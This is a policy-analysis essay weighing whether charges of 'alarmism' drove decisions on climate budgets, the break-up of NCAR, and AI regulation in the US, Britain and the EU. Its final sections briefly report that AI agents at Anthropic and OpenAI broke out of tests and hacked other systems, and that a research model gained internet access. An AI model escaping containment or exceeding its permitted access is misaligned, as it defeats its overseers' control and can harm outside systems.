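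Later presidents also treated the two parts of the statement differently. Every Democratic president since Reagan has cancelled the abortion rule, and every Republican except George H. W. Bush, who inherited it, has brought it back, most recently Donald Trump in January 2025. Opinions of Ehrlich's forecasts have not shifted with each change of party, so abortion politics explains the funding rule much better than Simon's influence does. Simon probably influenced how the Reagan administration talked about population, and he may have made it easier for officials who cared little about abortion to accept the rule.

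### Climate research budgets since 1993

The US Global Change Research Program coordinates climate research across federal agencies and adds up what they spend. These figures are approximate.

| Fiscal year | Spending | In 2016 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $1.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 1995 | $1.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 2006 | $1.7 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 2016 | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |

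Adjusted for inflation, spending fell by nearly 30% between 1995 and 2006. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives throughout, and some were openly contemptuous of climate science. In 1995 Dana Rohrabacher, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for environmental research, held hearings on whether scientists had exaggerated global warming and other dangers. This fits the idea that the rhetoric cost climate scientists money.

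Other details make the fit worse. NASA's satellites account for most of the total, so spending can fall just because engineers have finished building one. Congress was also trying to balance the federal budget in the 1990s. Spending recovered between 2006 and 2016, even though that decade included Climategate, the withdrawn claim about Himalayan glaciers and six more years of a Republican House. During Trump's first term, Congress largely rejected the White House's requested cuts to climate research.

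The accusations may still have kept spending lower than it would otherwise have been, but nobody can observe the budget Congress would have passed if it had never heard them.

### "Environmental alarmism" in the 2026 budget

In its budget request to Congress for fiscal year 2026, the White House (2025) wrote that education grants from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had been used to "spread environmental alarmism". Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's requests, complained in his covering letter about spending on "radical gender and climate ideologies". According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Vought also faulted the National Science Foundation (NSF) for research on "speculative impacts from extreme climate scenarios". Some climate scientists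 had made a milder version of this criticism when they asked colleagues to stop treating RCP8.5 as the likely future.

Congress had a clear chance to act on these accusations. The dollar figures in the table are from AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists.

| Agency | 2025 | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | $6.18 billion | $4.52 billion | $6.17 billion |
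| NSF | $9.06 billion | $3.90 billion | $8.75 billion |
| US Geological Survey | $1.45 billion | $0.89 billion | $1.42 billion |

The House passed the compromise by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and the administration endorsed it, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026. The funding totals are for whole agencies, and much of the money has nothing to do with climate, but AGU notes that Congress also protected programmes the White House had wanted to eliminate.

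The rhetoric doesn't explain the request very well either. The White House wanted to cut NSF by 57%, but the foundation mostly funds physics, biology, computing and other subjects that nobody had called alarmist. It also asked for a 23% cut in all non-defence spending that Congress sets each year, according to *Hot Takes*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists. An administration seeking cuts this large would probably have cut climate research whatever it thought of climate forecasts, though perhaps by less.

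Congress's vote did not settle what agencies would do with the money. FAS points out that the administration had also withheld funds that Congress approved. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, NSF terminated more than 100 climate-related research grants in June 2025. A court later ordered some of them restored.

The White House sought cuts again for fiscal year 2027. Its *Ending the Green New Scam* (2026) repeats the sentence about environmental alarmism almost word for word. The American Institute of Physics reported that the request would cut $1.6 billion from NOAA's $6.2 billion budget and close the agency's research office. Members of the House science committee criticised the proposal at a hearing.

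### The National Center for Atmospheric Research

On 16 December 2025 Vought announced on X that NSF would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado. He called the center "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country" and said any vital work, such as weather research, would move elsewhere. NCAR employs more than 800 people in Boulder, according to Axios' *National Science Foundation signals plan to break up NCAR* (2026). The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a group of 129 universities and colleges, has run NCAR for NSF since 1960.

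This should be the clearest case of the word "alarmism" causing a decision, because the official in charge gave it as his reason. But UCAR sued, and the government had to hand over internal documents that show how the decision developed. Most of this timeline comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* and the Environmental Defense Fund's complaint.

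| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Vought decides that NSF should start breaking up NCAR |
| 19 November | An OMB official sends him a plan to split off the supercomputer and aircraft and to stop climate modelling |
| 15 December | Trump attacks Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, for refusing to free Tina Peters |
| 16 December | Vought announces the break-up and mentions "climate alarmism" |
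| 17 December | OMB staff list the research they are "taking action against" |
| 23 January 2026 | NSF asks the public for comments by 13 March |
| 12 February | NSF tells NCAR that it has already decided to transfer the supercomputer |
| 1 June | A judge blocks the transfer; Peters leaves prison |
| 20 August | The Environmental Defense Fund files a second lawsuit |

Vought had therefore approved the break-up at least several weeks before he publicly called the centre alarmist. He could have held that opinion for years, so the timing doesn't prove he was insincere. What his staff wrote in private is better evidence of whether he was.

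*Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) quotes emails sent the day after the announcement. One OMB official objected to NCAR's research on human-caused warming because it "directly supports international agreements like the Paris Accord", the 2015 climate treaty, which the administration opposed. The official also objected to the atmospheric chemistry laboratory because its findings informed emissions regulations that the administration did not support. Another official had listed that laboratory among the work to keep because it also helps forecast weather and wildfires.

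The complaint in these passages is that other people found NCAR's research useful for policies the administration disliked, not that its forecasts had failed or its scientists had exaggerated. Martinez (2026), writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the break-up, draws a similar conclusion in *Documents Show Real Reason Why the White House Wants to Break Up*. On this evidence, the charge of "alarmism" served mostly to justify a decision that officials had made for policy reasons.

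Someone who thinks the rhetoric matters could reply that officials may oppose the Paris agreement because decades of talk about failed predictions convinced them that warming is harmless. The emails can't rule that out, because they show what the staff wanted to stop but not how they came to want it.

### Was it about Colorado?

Colorado Democrats linked the NCAR announcement to the imprisonment of Peters, a former county election clerk, rather than to climate. She was in state prison for her part in a breach of voting-system data after the 2020 election. Trump had tried to pardon her, but presidents can't pardon state crimes. In the week of the NCAR announcement, the federal government also cancelled $109 million in transport grants for Colorado, according to Wyoming Public Media (2026). Asked about NCAR, a senior White House official said Coloradans might be better served by a governor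 who wanted to work with Trump.

Judge R. Brooke Jackson thought this evidence supported an inference that retaliation "played at least some role". The plan dates from November, so the mid-December quarrel didn't give Vought the idea, though Trump had been pressing Polis about Peters for months. The quarrel could well explain when Vought made the announcement and why NCAR's managers had no warning.

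Polis commuted Peters's sentence, and she left prison on the day Jackson issued his order, according to PBS's *Colorado elections clerk Tina Peters released from prison after governor commutes sentence* (2026). If the break-up was meant only to pressure Polis, the administration no longer needed it. Yet in August the Environmental Defense Fund still thought the threat to NCAR's climate research was serious enough to sue over, according to Clark's *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research* (2026). This is only modest evidence for the policy explanation, because governments often continue with a plan after their original reason for it has gone.

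### Where the break-up stands

Jackson's order stops NSF from taking the supercomputer in Wyoming away from UCAR while the case continues, but it leaves the rest of the plan alone. When NCAR's managers asked one NSF official why they were losing the supercomputer, he answered, "Because NSF has said so." Jackson found that NSF had probably broken the law by giving no explanation for the transfer and by deciding on it a month before its own deadline for comments.

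NSF never formally relied on the charge of alarmism, so the judge did not have to consider whether it was true. An agency that used the charge as an official reason would have had to support it with evidence, which Vought did not have to do when he made it on X.

The injunction is the latest ruling in the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation* (2026). The second lawsuit challenges the decisions to end NCAR's climate research and close its headquarters, the Mesa Laboratory. Congress has done less for NCAR than for the agencies' budgets. According to AIP, Colorado's two senators held up a package of spending bills to demand full funding for the centre, and a House committee rejected an amendment to keep it operating. Legislators settled for asking NSF to report on how it plans to manage its research centres.

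Meanwhile the centre is shrinking. *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer* (Zhang, 2026) reported that UCAR had lost eight employees who worked directly with the supercomputer and another 16 from other laboratories, and that Jackson expected more to resign without an injunction. *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center* (Waldman, 2026) described equipment offered for sale and important projects on hold. Announcing a decision can do this kind of damage even if a court eventually overturns it, because scientists who have taken other jobs may not come back.

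### Climate regulation

Party control predicts American climate policy better than rhetoric does. Critics were accusing climate scientists of alarmism in both 2022 and 2025, but control of Congress had changed in between. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law so far, with no Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans repealed much of the law's support for clean energy, and no Democrat voted for the repeal.

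One explanation is that voters take cues from politicians they trust. In an experiment published in 2018, the psychologists Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman found that both Democrats and Republicans supported a climate policy more when they believed their own party had proposed it. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined many American polls from 2002 to 2010 and found that public concern about climate change followed statements by party leaders and the state of the economy, and that new scientific information made little difference.

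Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of news coverage and found more messages from Democrats urging action than from Republicans doubting the science. They argued that many Republican voters became sceptical by reacting against the Democrats. If so, a Republican could have turned against climate policy without ever hearing an accusation of alarmism or learning of a failed prediction.

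Corporate lobbying is another explanation for the failure of climate legislation. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. It passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate the following year. They used share prices to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose, compared this with what the companies spent on lobbying, and concluded that lobbying had reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. The estimate depends on a model of how lobbying works, but nobody has produced a comparable figure for the effect of accusations of alarmism.

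Industry funding and rhetoric partly overlap as explanations, because some of the money pays for the rhetoric. ExxonMobil gave about $2 million to the Competitive Enterprise Institute before ending its support around 2005, and the institute later published the list of 29 failed predictions. However, most lobbying happens in private meetings about the details of a bill, where mentioning Ehrlich would not help much.

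Some accusations clearly came after the decisions they supported. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, in March 2001, mainly because it exempted China and India and would harm the American economy. The following year, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to defend the position they already held by continuing to make "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". The Environmental Protection Agency's repeal of the endangerment finding in February 2026 fits this pattern because the agency dropped the Energy Department's report on exaggerated climate science and went ahead on legal grounds.

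The treaty to protect the ozone layer is the best example of a policy adopted despite claims that the danger was exaggerated. In the 1980s some officials in the Reagan administration made that claim, and newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses instead of a treaty. Reagan signed it anyway, and the Senate approved it in 1988 by 83 votes to none. Chemical companies had begun to expect profits from substitutes, so they had much less reason to resist the treaty than oil and coal companies have had to resist climate policy.

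### After Y2K

No published study seems to have found that Y2K reduced later spending on technology risks. American companies did buy fewer computers in 2001, but the dot-com crash had begun the year before, and many firms had just replaced their old machines because of Y2K. Federal spending on computer security grew in the following years, largely because of the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In the closest research, Mark Anderson, Rajiv Banker and Sury Ravindran found in 2006 that large American firms that had spent more on Y2K tended to be worth more afterwards, but this is little evidence of whether their managers took the next warning seriously.

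Climate sceptics began citing Y2K within weeks of a quiet New Year, so anyone who wanted to cut a security budget could have made the same argument. Managers may have done so in meetings that left no record. A researcher could look for the effect by checking whether organisations that spent heavily on Y2K and found few faults later spent less on security than similar organisations that found many.

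## Effects on funding and policy for AI

In November 2025, White House officials circulated a draft executive order against state AI laws. The draft dismissed a new California law as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might be catastrophic. The order Donald Trump signed three weeks later omitted that phrase. The draft is the clearest sign that accusations of alarmism have influenced official decisions about AI.

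The table applies the same four-question test as for population and climate.

| Decision | Main reason officials gave | Evidence that the charge of alarmism influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| California's governor vetoes SB 1047 (September 2024) | The bill covered models by cost and size, not by risk | Weak |
| Britain renames its AI Safety Institute (February 2025) | Focus on security and crime | Very weak |
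| The United States renames its institute (June 2025) | End "censorship and regulations" | Weak |
| The Senate removes a ban on state AI laws (July 2025) | Protecting children, artists and consumers | No visible effect |
| California passes SB 53 (September 2025) | Safety without stifling the industry | No visible effect |
| Trump signs an order against state AI laws (December 2025) | The AI race and the burden of 50 sets of rules | Good for the draft's wording, weak for the decision |
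| EU powers over general-purpose models begin (August 2026) | Enforcing a law passed in 2024 | No visible effect |
| Trump rejects binding rules (September 2026) | The race with China, and the danger is a "hoax" | Strong as a justification, weak as a cause |
| Britain's prime minister calls for human control of AI (November 2026) | AI may soon improve itself without human direction | No visible effect |

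### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. The timing fits the idea that such rhetoric influenced the change.

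Kyle's own statements suggest that he did not consider warnings about risks from AI models alarmist. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this.

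Both documents also stress that the institute does not work on bias or freedom of speech, the parts of "AI safety" that American Republicans disliked most. A wish for good relations with the new administration in Washington and to attract AI companies explains the new name better than doubts about the danger do. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which is central to the extinction argument.

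Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He did not mention failed predictions or exaggerated fears, though his instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, could be a polite way of excluding speculative ones. He also told the centre to look for covert, malicious behaviour in foreign systems, so he had not ruled out everything that worries AI risk researchers.

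The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that American diplomats must now use it in emails, speeches and job titles. The second renaming reflected the president's preferred wording, which is a reason not to read too much into the first.

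### Budgets and grants

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress had set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, before the first renaming, so its budget has stayed about the same. In 2023, the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute. That was initial funding for more than one year, so the institute's spending of about £66 million a year by 2025 doesn't indicate a cut.

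The American centre has problems besides funding. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months and has not been permanently replaced. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. These are signs of neglect, but nobody in the government has publicly justified them by saying AI risks are exaggerated. In June the House science committee approved a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

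Most of the money for AI safety research outside AI companies has come from philanthropists. Nobody publishes a consistent annual total, and the available estimates are rough.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | Work on catastrophic risk from AI, estimated by Sebastian Farquhar |
| About 2020 | $10–50 million | The same, estimated by the philosopher Toby Ord |
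| 2023 | About $46 million | Grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, alone |
| 2024 | Somewhat over $100 million | Philanthropic and some government funding |

These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and there is no comparable total for 2025 or 2026. Still, funding grew several times over while "doomer" was becoming a common insult, though it might have grown faster without the insult. The worst known setback was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, which was unrelated to rhetoric and brought down a fund that had become one of the field's biggest donors.

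There is no well-known case of a funder publicly citing alarmism or failed predictions as a reason to refuse or withdraw support for AI safety research. This is only weak evidence that no funder has acted for those reasons, because foundations seldom explain their refusals in public. Future cuts will also be hard to interpret. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's senior science adviser told Congress in July 2026 that federal funding for scientific research as a whole would fall in 2027. A smaller grant for AI safety might therefore reflect that overall decline rather than any judgment about AI.

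### California's veto and the law that followed

People on both sides often credit this kind of rhetoric with the defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Opponents did use it; Yann LeCun, for example, said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

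Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill picked out models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", while a large model would face strict rules even when it did something trivial. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve.

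Newsom may have worded his veto message to avoid offending the bill's supporters, so his other remarks matter too. Twelve days before the veto, he told a technology conference that he had to distinguish between "demonstrable" and "hypothetical" risks and could not solve everything. He also called repeatedly for evidence in the veto message. These statements are a mild form of the charge of alarmism, which may have influenced him.

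Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 exactly a year later suggests that cost to companies mattered more. The law requires developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, at the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047. If that threshold had been Newsom's main objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The risk was also no less hypothetical in 2025, and critics still called it hypothetical. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so companies had much less to lose. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047, and Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

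### Washington against the states

In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws to Trump's tax bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The vote was a defeat for White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, and for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

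AI risk researchers can't claim the Senate's vote to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI laws as a victory for their arguments, because a senator could think the talk of extinction absurd and still oppose the moratorium. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote* quotes Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who led the opposition, as saying the moratorium could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her Democratic ally Maria Cantwell defended state consumer protection laws and mentioned robocalls and deepfakes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025).

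The White House then tried to do much the same by executive order. Tech Policy Press' *White House circulates draft executive order targeting state AI laws* reported that the November draft called laws such as California's the work of "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". A month earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The draft's wording is so close to his that it almost certainly came from him. *Rumored Trump EO* reproduces the draft's passage about "purely speculative suspicion", which was aimed at SB 53.

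Neither phrase remains in the signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gives four reasons for the order: the country is in a race with adversaries, 50 different sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, some state laws force "ideological bias" into models, and some reach beyond state borders. At the signing, Trump talked about the race and the difficulty of getting 50 approvals, according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025).

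The reverse happened with the climate centre in Colorado, where Russell Vought used the word "alarmism" in public and his staff gave other reasons in private. Officials had less to gain from sounding persuasive in a draft, so the draft is fairly good evidence that some of them believed the charge. They may have removed it to avoid annoying people they needed. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes a similar change. The signed order tells officials to exempt child safety laws when they ask Congress to override state laws, and the draft did not.

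But the charge probably did not cause the order. Sacks and Kratsios had wanted to stop state AI laws since at least the summer, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* attributes the order to months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. These companies had a commercial reason to prefer one set of rules or none.

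Competition with China is harder to separate from the charge of alarmism. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said he feared that a "fit of pessimism" and 1,200 state AI laws could make the country lose the race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Someone who believed Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction would have little reason to care whether an American or a Chinese company caused it. An official who treats the race as a good reason to avoid safety rules must also think either that the danger is small or that the rules wouldn't reduce it. Disbelief in the warnings may therefore influence many decisions for which officials mention only China, but the documents would not show this.

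The order had limited effect on the states. It creates a Justice Department task force to sue them and threatens to withhold some broadband money, but a president can't repeal a state law, and Gibson Dunn thought the lawsuits were unlikely to succeed. The California Governor's Office's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), published the day Trump signed the order, lists the state's law on catastrophic harm among those California meant to defend. Later that month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

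### The White House changes course, twice

At the start of his second term, Trump cancelled President Biden's AI order, which had asked developers to evaluate their models for safety. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May 2026 his staff were negotiating with the same developers about security because the staff could see how fast the models were improving.

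Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. R&D World reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had telephoned to argue that the order's 90-day review period would slow American companies down against China. Outsiders rarely change a decision about AI so visibly within a day. Their argument about China reportedly worked, but only briefly. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, and a directive on military and intelligence uses followed within days. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the two together as a more cautious approach.

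The administration was already divided when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Curi (2026) reported disagreements in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, a week before Coxon's posts. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards.

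Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) summarises The Atlantic's account of officials' positions on AI. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, seemed open to regulation, while Lutnick wanted the government not to interfere. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut ties with Anthropic because it would not drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. That dispute gave the administration a reason to dislike Anthropic that was unrelated to forecasts.

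Sacks had left his White House post in March and joined the president's council of science advisers, but he still had influence. Some officials who resented his influence had privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, according to Kaloi (2026) in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*. Sacks told CBS on 15 September that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" and that politicians had an incentive to amplify it before the midterm elections.

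Trump wrote his "hoax" posts of 14 September during this argument, publicly opposing several of his own officials who leaned towards regulation. The posts are the best candidate for a case where the rhetoric changed policy, but he had opposed binding rules since January 2025, long before he compared AI warnings with climate predictions, so the comparison helped him justify a position he already held. It could have discouraged Wiles and Bessent from pressing their case, though a president's opposition would have done so whatever reason he gave.

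Trump's other reason was China, but it is weaker than it sounds. According to Constantin, Trump put the American lead at about a year, which would leave room for a short delay. Trump also wrote that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to hold AI back, but Stan pointed out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position.

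### September to December 2026

*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes a range of proposals in Congress. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and imprison violators for up to 20 years, while a narrower bill from the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, rejected an emergency halt. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand.

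Johnson's objection was about ignorance rather than alarmism, and he wanted a summit with Trump and the heads of the AI companies. Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable before 2029 because the parties were so far apart and Trump could veto any bill. Those obstacles explain the lack of a law at least as well as any argument about failed predictions. But Mike Rogers, a Republican ally of Trump running for the Senate in Michigan, said Dario Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

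Later in September, after calling the danger a hoax, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, though his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force that includes Vance and Bessent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers, which Sacks had joined.

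Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the testing centre would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, some critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think the move could bring it more attention and money.

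In early November, the federal government still left AI companies largely to regulate themselves. Politicians who sincerely believed the danger was a hoax would not have needed a pact, a task force or a report on risks. Trump may have wanted to calm a worried public before the midterms, or the officials who favoured safeguards may have won a partial concession. The rhetoric did not stop the government from responding. It could help explain why the response was weak, but so could Trump's general dislike of regulation and the companies' lobbying.

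### Europe and Britain

European officials kept their rules despite hearing the same accusations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The law's accompanying code of practice lists loss of control over AI among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

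European legislators agreed on the timetable for the powers two years before the events of 2026, so the powers are not a response to those events. They are evidence only that the charge of alarmism did not lead anyone to cancel them. The Commission is also preparing to use them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests and hacked other systems.

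On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Trump had called such fears a hoax eleven weeks earlier. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the reporting of incidents. But Burnham suggested that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

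The contrast with the United States makes it harder to argue that the rhetoric had much influence of its own. Politicians everywhere could read the same posts and lists of failed predictions. Those who already favoured regulation mostly continued to favour it, and its opponents found another reason to oppose it.

### What the companies did

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had announced a two-week pause of some training in August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and staff must review a model before the company uses it internally or releases it.

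Anthropic went further without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. These decisions have a commercial cost, which makes it harder to believe that Anthropic's warnings are only marketing. However, a reputation for safety may also help a company that is preparing to sell shares.

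Anthropic slowed down in a way that critics of the AI companies had suggested. Sacks and Johnson had both argued that a company worried about the pace of AI development could slow itself down without asking Congress to restrain its competitors. The drawback is that those competitors can carry on. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
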